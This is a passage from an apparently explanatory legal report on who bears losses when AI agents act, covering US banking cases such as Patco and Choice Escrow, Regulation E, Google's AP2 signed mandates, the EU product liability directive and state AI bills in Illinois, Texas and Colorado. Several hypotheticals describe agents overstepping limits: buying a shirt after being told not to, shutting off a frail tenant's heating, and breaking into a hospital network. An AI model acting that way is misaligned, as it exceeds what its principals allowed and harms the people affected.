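The First Circuit sent the case back without giving Patco an outright win, because it was unclear what duties a customer has when its bank's procedure is unreasonable and because the facts were in dispute. Patco's consultant had found traces of malware, but the scan deleted the encryption key that investigators needed to work out what the malware had captured. A customer relying on section 4A-203 could lose its proof in the same way.

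The court also dismissed Patco's negligence claim, because Article 4A already sets the standard of care for both sides. It let Patco pursue claims for breach of contract and fiduciary duty, which might impose higher standards on the bank.

### The control that Choice Escrow turned down

Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, held buyers' money until their real estate purchases closed. Its bank, BancorpSouth, offered four controls:

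- Each employee had a user ID and password.
- Software called PassMark checked whether the employee was using a recognized computer, and asked challenge questions if not.
- The customer could cap the total it sent by wire each day.
- Under "dual control", a second employee had to log in separately and approve each payment.

Choice declined the daily cap and dual control, and signed a waiver acknowledging the risk of letting one person send money alone. In November 2009, it forwarded the bank a warning about thieves who used viruses to steal passwords, and asked whether the bank could limit transfers to foreign banks. The bank replied that it couldn't stop only foreign transfers, and again recommended dual control. Choice refused because one employee was often alone in the office.

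A virus later gave a thief an employee's login and let the thief imitate her computer, so PassMark detected nothing wrong. On March 17, 2010, the thief sent $440,000 to Cyprus.

In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, left the whole loss with Choice. It accepted that passwords and PassMark alone may no longer have been adequate by 2010. But dual control addressed the new threat, and Choice had knowingly turned it down. The staffing objection was weak, since one authorized employee could enter a payment in the morning and another could approve it in the afternoon.

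The court reasoned that only one in every few thousand people who receive a malicious email clicks the link, so two employees of the same company are unlikely to fall for the same scam. If each had a one in 3,000 chance of clicking, independent of the other, the chance of both clicking would be one in nine million. The true risk is higher because colleagues who receive the same convincing email don't act independently, but dual control was still a large improvement.

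Choice argued that a reasonable procedure must include a person who checks every payment for anything odd. The court rejected this as a general rule, noting that the bank had about 400,000 checking account customers. The ruling is compatible with *Patco*, because Ocean Bank's software had flagged the thefts and the bank did nothing, while BancorpSouth had no particular reason to suspect the payment to Cyprus. Choice's wires varied widely in size, and this was not its largest. The memo line read "invoice:equipment", which was odd for an escrow company, but the court did not expect bank staff to remember every customer's business.

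The bank also had to show good faith. The Eighth Circuit held that "technical compliance with a security procedure is not enough", because the bank must apply the procedure as both sides reasonably expect. The court's inquiry was narrow because the checks were automatic and left little to employees' discretion. A procedure that relied on an AI agent's judgment should get closer scrutiny, since the agent's decisions are harder for a customer to predict than a password check.

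Refusing dual control could cost Choice more than the $440,000, because the court let the bank seek its legal fees under their contract.

Under Article 4A, the answers to the five questions about approved procedures form an unusual combination. The bank and customer approved the procedure themselves and designed it for exactly the risk that occurred, a thief posing as the customer. The bank was free to do more than the procedure required. Compliance still shifted the whole loss to Choice, but only after a court had independently judged the procedure adequate. The main exceptions are for bad faith and for thieves who got no access or information from the customer's side.

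### Consumer accounts and cards

Article 4A does not apply to consumer transfers covered by the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Regulation E, which implements the Act, gives a bank much less protection for following its security procedure. A consumer who reports a stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. The limit for slower reports is generally $500, but a consumer who fails to report a fraudulent transfer within 60 days of the bank statement that shows it can lose everything taken after that. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized, and a consumer's carelessness does not raise the limits. Patco called its bank the morning after it learned of the thefts, so a consumer in its position would probably have lost no more than $50.

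These protections suit theft better than an AI agent's mistakes. Under Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone else a card or code is generally responsible for that person's transfers, even those that go beyond what the consumer allowed, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. A bank could argue that this rule also covers a shopper who connects an agent to a checking account. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed, because the rule refers to a "person" and an AI agent may not count as one.

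A separate law covers credit cards. It limits cardholders' liability for unauthorized charges to $50 and lets them dispute some problems with the goods. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that shoppers' grounds for disputing an agent's purchase therefore depend on which card they used.

If the cardholder wins, the card networks' rules determine which business pays. For online purchases, the merchant generally bears the cost of a fraudulent charge. The bank that issued the card usually bears it instead if it verified the buyer through an extra check such as 3-D Secure, which may ask for a code or approval in a banking app. That resembles Article 4A, because completing an agreed check shifts the loss. But the check establishes only who the buyer is, not what the buyer told an agent to do.

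### Signed mandates for agents' purchases

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the AI company can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet none connects the charge to the task. If the agent is using an access token that the user approved weeks earlier, the retailer never learns of the instruction not to buy.

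The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is meant to supply the missing connection. It uses *mandates*, signed digital statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. As in the case of the emailed attachments, the principle is that an approval should cover an action's details.

One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a request to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

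1. The agent turns the request into conditions, such as the model of shoe and the maximum price. A screen that no language model controls shows them to the user, who approves and signs them. These signed conditions are called open mandates. They specify the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. When the price falls to $95, the merchant prepares and signs a checkout *c*, which lists the item and the price.
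3. The agent signs two closed mandates, one authorizing the purchase and the other the payment. Both are tied to Hash(*c*), so nobody can attach them to a different purchase.
4. The merchant computes Hash(*c*) again and checks that the purchase meets the user's conditions. The company that supplies the card credentials checks the payment. Both must use ordinary deterministic code for this, even if they use language models elsewhere.
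5. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts that record whether they accepted or rejected the mandates.

A user who is present approves the final checkout directly. The specification also accepts signatures that trace back to a list of trusted agent providers rather than to the user's own credential. The merchant would then rely on the provider to have obtained the user's consent.

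If the agent pays $120 for the shoes, the purchase breaks the price condition, so the mandates are good evidence against any business that accepted it. But suppose the agent pays $95 and buys the wrong size, because it left the size out of the conditions and the user did not notice. Every check succeeds, and the user's signature becomes evidence for the merchant. The agent made this mistake when translating the user's request into conditions, and AP2 does not specify how an agent should do that.

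In the shirt case, the user had not signed a mandate to buy anything. A retailer that required mandates would have refused the order, and one that accepted it through an old access token would have no mandate to show in a dispute.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes signed mandates for other kinds of agent action too. Software between the agent and its tools would take each action the agent attempted and allow it, block it or refer it to a person. A permitted action could still be unwise because, as Racioppi writes, "constraints bound *authority*, not *judgment*". The system is unfinished, and Racioppi acknowledges that treating a mandate as a legal act of delegation is not settled doctrine. Hardware attestation could also prove which program checked the mandate.

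### Who pays for a disputed purchase

According to its documentation, AP2 is meant to supply evidence that helps payment networks decide who is accountable, and its specification leaves dispute handling to others. Existing consumer laws and card rules therefore still determine who bears a loss, and an AP2 mandate mainly changes what each side can prove.

According to the specification for UCP, a related shopping protocol, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. PayPal expects mandates to give merchants stronger protection in disputes, though it sells payment services to those merchants. The benefit depends on how widely businesses use mandates. *SoK*, a survey of agent payment security by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 early that year, before the current version was released. AP2's developers have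 since moved the standards work to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is also developing a way for merchants, banks and networks to see what a consumer authorized an agent to do. They do not routinely exchange this information today. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would direct a federal agency to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's authority. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require evidence that connects the different companies' records.

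A New York enforcement attorney suggested at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. This rule resembles the starting point of Article 4A, which also places the loss on the company that chose the safeguards. A mandate would make the rule easier to apply because it would record the limit the agent exceeded. The rule would not help a shopper whose agent stayed within badly written conditions.

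A business whose agent pays from a commercial account is in a weaker position than a consumer. Suppose the agent misreads an invoice and sends $50,000 to the wrong supplier. The bank could argue that agency law makes the order the company's own. If that argument failed, the bank could still rely on its security procedure. Section 4A-203 would probably not help the company, because the order came from its own system. A company that gives one agent two employees' logins would also defeat dual control, because the agent could then give both approvals.

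### People who agreed to nothing

Choice Escrow lost because the bank had explained dual control and offered it twice, and Choice had declined it for convenience. The frail tenant whose heating an AI agent turned off had no such choice. The property manager chose the procedure alone, and the tenant never saw it or a safer alternative. Article 4A makes banks responsible for offering reasonable procedures partly because they are in the best position to judge them, and that reasoning also applies to the manager.

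The losses also differ. A thief can usually take no more than an account's balance and available credit, so a bank and its customer can estimate their exposure and insure against it. A refund with interest restores most of what the customer lost, but a court award to the tenant can't undo an injury. The harm to the tenant also came from the manager's own agent following the procedure, rather than from a thief getting past it as in the bank cases.

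Even in *Choice Escrow*, only Choice and its bank had consented to the security procedure. The account held home buyers' money, and the buyers had not waived dual control. The court decided only that Choice could not recover the $440,000 from its bank. The waiver would be a poor defense against a buyer whose money was missing, because the buyer could cite it as proof that Choice had refused a safer way to handle the money.

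A property manager might try to create the missing agreement by putting its shutoff policy in the lease. To resemble Article 4A, the lease would have to offer tenants a reasonable alternative, such as a phone call before every shutoff, and a court would have to be able to find the policy inadequate for a particular tenant. Even then, the manager would have no agreement with a guest staying in the apartment, who would not have signed the lease.

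## The European Union's product liability rules

In the European Union, the maker of a defective product can't use a lease or any other contract to avoid compensating anyone the product injures. This rule is in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law and imposes strict liability for software as well as physical goods. The full text as adopted, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), opens with explanatory recitals that help courts interpret the articles. The recitals make clear that an AI system counts as a product even if customers only use it through the cloud.

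The directive covers products that first go on sale or into commercial use on or after December 9, 2026. It originally said "after 9 December". Because the old law covers only products from before that day, neither law would have covered a product launched on December 9. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

### When a deployer counts as a manufacturer

The tenant whose heating an AI agent turned off could claim under the directive without having bought anything, because it protects any person who suffers a harm it covers. Those harms are death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a shopper whose agent bought the wrong shoes. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in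 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses.

The main defendant is the manufacturer. If it is based outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative there. A distributor is liable only if it fails to identify its supplier or a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked. A company that merely uses a product is not on the list, so most deployers fall outside the directive. But a deployer counts as a manufacturer if it does any of the following:

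- It puts its own name or trademark on an agent and so presents itself as the maker.
- It develops an agent for its own use and starts using it commercially.
- It substantially modifies someone else's agent, outside the original manufacturer's control, and then uses or supplies it commercially.

The rule on own use could apply to many companies, since many build agents by connecting a purchased model to their own tools. Courts will have to decide how much of this work counts as developing a product, but a company can't avoid liability just because it never sold the agent.

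Product safety law determines which modifications are substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a modification is substantial under the directive if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Suppose a property manager buys an agent designed to schedule repairs and writes a policy telling it which contractors to call, as the vendor would have expected. If the manager also connects the agent to the boiler, which the vendor never planned for, the agent has a new purpose and can leave people without heat. The manager would probably be liable as a manufacturer, unless the manager can prove that the defect was in a part of the product the change did not affect. The vendor would not have consented to the connection merely by making it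 technically possible.

### Safety requirements and defects

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. A manufacturer therefore cannot show that a product is free of defects just by proving that it met every legal requirement. The court must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users, any relevant safety requirements and the product's ability to keep learning. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

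A warning does not make a defective product safe. But a product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market. A claimant could not win just by showing that a more accurate safety filter was available, though the filter's error rate would still be relevant to how much safety the public could expect.

### Disclosure and the burden of proof

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Articles 9 and 10 make this easier in several steps:

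1. The claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court then orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the claimant proves an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
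3. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of such a defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest. Someone injured by an AI system does not have to explain how it works to get this help.

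The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

A product that breaches safety rules is presumed defective, but one that complies is not presumed safe. American negligence law has a similar imbalance. European countries have less freedom than American states to change it, because the directive generally forbids them to adopt stricter or more lenient rules on the matters it covers, and national law may not limit a manufacturer's liability. A European country probably could not copy the Texas presumption that protects designs that met federal safety standards.

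The claimant usually has to prove the defect, so a presumption that compliant products are safe would add little unless it were hard to rebut, as in Texas. Manufacturers may still find it unfair that they pay for compliance and get no presumption in return.

### Defects that the law itself caused

Article 11 exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". Under the recitals, compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect.

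Suppose a regulation requires every heating agent to shut off the boiler when a gas sensor sounds, and forbids any override. A false alarm then leaves a tenant in the cold because nobody can restart the heat. If the missing override is a defect, the regulation caused it, and the manufacturer has a defense. American makers of generic drugs were in a similar position because they could not legally change their labels. If the regulation had merely allowed agents without an override, the manufacturer could have added one, and the defense would not apply. The defense also does not cover a procedure that a company wrote for itself, because such a procedure is not a legal requirement.

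The other exemptions are also narrow for software. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available anywhere. The company's own ignorance is not enough. A manufacturer can also normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect lies in software or a missing safety update that is still under its control. That control lasts for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A record that an agent passed every test on the day of delivery would therefore not protect a developer whose later update made the agent dangerous.

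Nor can the developer of a defective agent reduce what it owes the tenant by pointing to the property manager's careless policy.

### What a compliance record does

A court can order a manufacturer to hand over its compliance record as evidence. A manufacturer that refuses faces a presumption of defect, so it can't produce its records only when they help its case. Handing over millions of signed log entries may not be enough, since the recitals allow courts to require new documents that compile or classify the existing evidence.

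In the case of the unapproved email, Zhao left open who should bear the uncertainty when a log has a gap. These rules partly answer that question. The gap counts against the manufacturer if it withholds the missing entries, or if the law required the product to be able to log its operation and the product could not. But if no law required a log and nobody kept one, the manufacturer has nothing to disclose, and the claimant has to rely on other evidence or on the special help for complex cases.

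A good record can also rebut a presumption. Suppose a court finds an agent defective because it could shut off heating without a person's approval. The court then presumes that the defect caused a tenant's illness, because illness from cold is typical of such a defect. If the boiler controller's log shows that the heat was off for only ten minutes, the manufacturer has strong evidence that the defect did not cause the illness.

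A record could instead prove the tenant's case, as in a negligence claim, if it shows that the agent worked as designed and never checked whether anyone depended on the heating. Proof that the company followed a careful internal approval process would be no defense, because liability does not depend on fault.

A defendant may have to disclose much more than the log. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that many member states do not protect communications with a company's in-house lawyers from disclosure. An in-house lawyer's warning about a gap in the agent's design could therefore end up in court.

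### National laws on the eve of the deadline

Each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law by December 9, 2026, because the directive does not apply to companies directly. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken initial steps, and five had made no known public progress. Of the twelve, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were furthest along and expected to adopt their laws in the fall. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria consulted on a draft until November 12, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4. In countries that miss the deadline, injured people may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

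The national laws will differ. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the rule on complex cases, which may make the presumptions easier to obtain. Finland's draft also omits the defense for undiscoverable defects, as the directive allows. Denmark would let courts order a manufacturer to create new documents from existing information. Finnish courts could only order a manufacturer to present its existing evidence in a certain way, and there would be no fines for refusing, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

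### The rules for other deployers

The directive leaves national fault law in place, and that law governs a deployer who does not count as a manufacturer. According to a 2022 proposal published on EU Monitor, the injured person usually has to prove fault and causation. They cannot rely on the directive's disclosure rules or presumptions. A compliance record would therefore have much the same role as in an American negligence case.

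The EU's AI Act gives some deployers more specific duties. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most of these duties concern *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. The deployer of such a system must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. The system must automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. Providers and deployers must keep these logs for at least six months, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026).

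Under the product liability directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would let a provider delete the decisive log long before that period ends.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards needed for compliance were late. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety laws, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Claimants will therefore be unable to rely on a breach of the AI Act's logging duty for almost a year after the product liability rules take effect.

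These duties may not apply to the heating agent. Under the amended Act, software intended only for efficiency, automation or convenience is not a "safety component", so an agent that manages repairs could fall outside the high-risk category.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault claims easier. The Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) explains that the directive would have covered claims against users of AI as well as providers and developers. Companies could have claimed too, and for any damage that national law compensates. The directive would therefore have covered the deployers and the financial losses that the product liability rules leave out.

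It contained two main presumptions. If a defendant disobeyed a court order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care which that evidence was meant to prove, according to the proposal's text on EU Monitor. The court would also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did, under conditions that McCormick (2022), in *New EU liability rules on AI*, sets out:

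- The defendant had breached a legal duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
- The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the system did or failed to do.
- The system's output, or its failure to produce one, had led to the damage.

The claimant would still have had to prove fault, unless the court presumed it because the defendant withheld evidence. The presumption about causation would therefore have posed little risk to a deployer that had met its legal duties. It would have helped someone who could prove that a company skipped a legally required check but could not show how skipping it affected the agent's decision. It would have done little for the tenant, because no law required the property manager to look for frail residents, and the effect of not looking is easy to understand.

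Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission announced plans in February 2025 to withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement" on it. The withdrawal became official that October.

Some members of the European Parliament want the proposal back. In an October 2026 debate, the Socialist member Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The center-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kokalari's answer misses the main gap, which is that the AI Act sets rules for reducing risks but does not compensate anyone who gets hurt. An injured person suing an ordinary deployer still has to prove both fault and causation under national law.

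## Bills and statutes on a compliance defense for AI

The European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made claims over AI easier to win. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, from February 2026, would have barred some of the largest claims against AI developers that published a safety plan. This kind of statutory protection for those who meet listed conditions is called a *safe harbor*. The bill stalled, and the AI laws that American states have passed give compliance much less weight in lawsuits.

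### The Illinois safe harbor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have protected only developers. The bill defines a developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a *frontier model*, which is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations or more than $100 million of computing. That would probably include OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. A property manager that runs a purchased agent would not be protected. OpenAI would be protected even when it ran its own agents, because it would still be a developer.

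The safe harbor applied only to *critical harm*, which the bill defines by size and by cause. At least 100 people must die or suffer serious injury, or property damage must reach $1 billion. A frontier model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways:

- through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- through conduct that had no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it.

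The size threshold has an odd result. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's network on its own and shuts down equipment. If 99 patients are seriously hurt, they can sue the developer for negligence as usual, but if 100 are, the developer can claim the safe harbor against all of them.

To qualify, a developer would have had to meet three conditions:

1. It published a safety and security protocol on its website and adhered to it before releasing the model.
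2. It published a transparency report at the time of release, summarizing its risk assessments and what it did about the risks it found.
3. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

The protocol had to summarize seven subjects, including how the company tests for critical harms, what it does to prevent them and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But the bill set no standard that the tests or precautions had to meet. The protocol had to describe "whether and how" outsiders would assess the risks, so a company could comply by writing that none would. The company could also redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Because only adherence before release counted, a company that promised to monitor its model and stopped a month after release might have kept its protection.

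A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially in capabilities or risks from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. OpenAI had raised a similar idea in an August 2025 letter to California's governor, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). The federal agency would have been an outside evaluator, but it would not have had to conclude that the model was safe.

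The third condition would have eliminated claims for ordinary carelessness. Suppose a developer's badly trained testers miss an obvious way to get a model's help with a biological weapon. Even if the victims proved that any competent company would have found it, they would lose unless the company had been reckless, which usually means it knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The bill does not specify which side would have the burden of proof on recklessness. A company like Riegel Textile, whose officials had written about the danger of its pajama fabric, would probably have lost the protection.

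SB 3444 therefore let a procedure that the company approved for itself defeat claims outright. The makers of the catheter, the weedkiller and the generic stomach drug also defeated claims outright, but a federal agency had reviewed their products or labels. Even Michigan's former immunity for drug makers required FDA approval.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team argued in testimony that inconsistent state rules could create friction without making anyone much safer. Spokesperson Jamie Radice told reporters, "We support approaches like this because they focus on what matters most", namely reducing serious harm while keeping the technology available.

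Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Two law professors criticized the bill on similar grounds. Anat Lior of Drexel University said the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores a company's state of mind, so requiring intent or recklessness sets "the bar very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that companies would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

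Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which campaigned for a stricter bill, cited a poll in which 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question as Wisor described it left out SB 3444's conditions, so the poll is better evidence of the public's general attitude toward such exemptions than of its view of that bill.

In written testimony to the Illinois Senate in May, Niedermeyer said that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes the testimony, in which Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward coordinated national standards and had said nothing about the safe harbor.

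That explanation is hard to reconcile with how the bill worked. Under SB 3444, developers had to publish the protocol and the report only if they wanted the safe harbor, so without the safe harbor there would be almost nothing left to support. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Bill Cunningham, had also called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer. OpenAI's new position was still a real change, because the company also endorsed a competing bill with outside audits.

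In April, Cunningham conceded that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline several times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. The Illinois General Assembly's official history, *SB3444* (2026), records no vote.

### The law Illinois passed instead

On July 6, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers' safety practices, after California and New York, and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

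The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version one chamber passed before the governor signed the law, covers frontier developers and places its main duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor to check that they do. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

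Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, as with the California and New York laws. The bill gives injured people no new right to sue, but it preserves all their "rights or remedies under existing law". A developer that passes every audit can therefore still face a negligence claim. The audit may help the plaintiff, because the auditor must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

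SB 315 does not protect deployers either, and its duties fall on developers. A deployer might cite a clean audit as evidence that it chose its model with care. But the audit checks for dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons that could injure more than 50 people, and would reveal little about how an agent treats a frail tenant.

### Ohio's defense for data breaches

SB 3444's supporters could have copied the defense against private lawsuits in Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018. A business can use it against a tort claim that poor security led to a breach of personal information. The business must have created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes voluntary standards. The program must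 also suit the business's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data.

Ohio's law protects deployers because it covers businesses that hold personal data, not just those that make software. The business must have a written program and show that it followed it, and a compliance record would help show this. For example, if the program required a person to approve every outgoing file, the grants and the gateway's delivery log could help prove that the business had followed that rule.

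The law is also easier to justify than SB 3444. Outside experts wrote the frameworks with data theft in mind, and a court can decide whether a particular program conforms to them. Under the banking rule, a judge similarly decides whether a security procedure was commercially reasonable. But the defense covers only data breaches, so it would not help a property manager whose AI agent made a tenant ill, however good the firm's cybersecurity.

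Other states offer businesses less protection. Connecticut bars punitive damages in some data-breach cases if the business followed a similar program, and Texas does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Victims can still recover their actual losses. A legislature could take this approach to AI agents if it wanted to reward good records without leaving injured people to bear their own losses.

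### Texas and Colorado

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to deployers as well as developers. It bans a few uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defense if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management guidance for generative AI or another recognized framework.

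This defense works only against the state. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, which creates no private right to sue, so an injured tenant would bring an ordinary negligence claim, to which the defense does not apply. Following NIST's voluntary guidance also would not trigger the separate Texas presumption for products that meet mandatory federal standards.

Colorado has moved away from rewarding compliance. Its 2024 AI act gave companies that followed it a presumption of reasonable care in state enforcement cases. It also had a defense, similar to Texas's, for companies that found and fixed their own violations. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

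The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or an apartment. A deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool, explain a bad outcome within 30 days, offer a human review where commercially reasonable, and keep compliance records for three years. But complying with the law "is not a defense" to a violation of any other law, and product liability claims and other existing remedies remain available. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties.

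Suppose a property manager uses an AI tool to score rental applicants, and a rejected applicant wins $100,000 for unlawful discrimination. Proof that the manager gave every required notice would not defeat the claim, but the law requires the court to divide fault between the manager, as deployer, and the tool's developer. If the manager was 70 percent at fault and the developer 30 percent, the manager's share would be $70,000. A contract that required the manager to also pay the developer's share would generally be void. The developer would not be liable under this rule if the manager had used the tool in a way the developer never intended or advertised.

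Colorado's standard for human review also requires more than many approval logs could prove. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant evidence and must not default to the tool's output. A signed record that Alvarez clicked "approve" would not show that the review met any of these requirements.

The law would probably not apply to the heating agent, because it excludes routine scheduling and workflow management. Its start date of January 1, 2027 may also be delayed. Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the original act in court, and Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in June that a judge had paused enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction.

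### Protection in return for certification or disclosure

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private organizations to certify AI developers' systems. Certification would have given a developer a defense against claims for personal injury or property damage. Certification is a better basis for protection than a company's own protocol, because an outsider judges the system. But certifiers who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, and a general certificate would be little evidence of how a particular deployer used the system. SB 813 was written for developers, so the property manager could not have relied on it. Connecticut's legislature was more cautious, passing a bill in 2026 for a voluntary pilot program in which independent organizations would assess AI systems, Transformer reports.

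The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, comes much closer to accepting documents alone. It covers AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. A developer would be immune from claims over a tool's errors if it published, and kept up to date, a description of the model's training, testing and limits and the specification for how the model should behave. Nobody outside the company would have to find the tool safe. The immunity would not cover recklessness or fraud.

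The RISE Act would leave deployers worse off than they are now. If a doctor relied on a tool's mistaken diagnosis, the patient could sue the doctor or the hospital but not the developer. The bill relies on professionals to judge a tool's limits from what the developer publishes. That may be reasonable when a radiologist reviews each scan, but it is much less reasonable when an agent acts before anyone can check its work.

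### Measures that favor claimants

California's AB 316 bars the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but a company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its conduct did not cause the harm, or that someone else was at fault. A compliance record remains useful for these arguments, but proof that nobody told the agent to do something harmful would not be a defense in itself.

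Several proposals in Congress would increase liability. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill under which both developers and operators of AI agents could face civil and criminal liability for hacking. The bill is unusual in naming operators, who would often be deployers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

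Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, also from October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as a way for people harmed by AI to seek damages from developers. The draft would not give deployers a defense, but they might benefit if a developer shared the cost.

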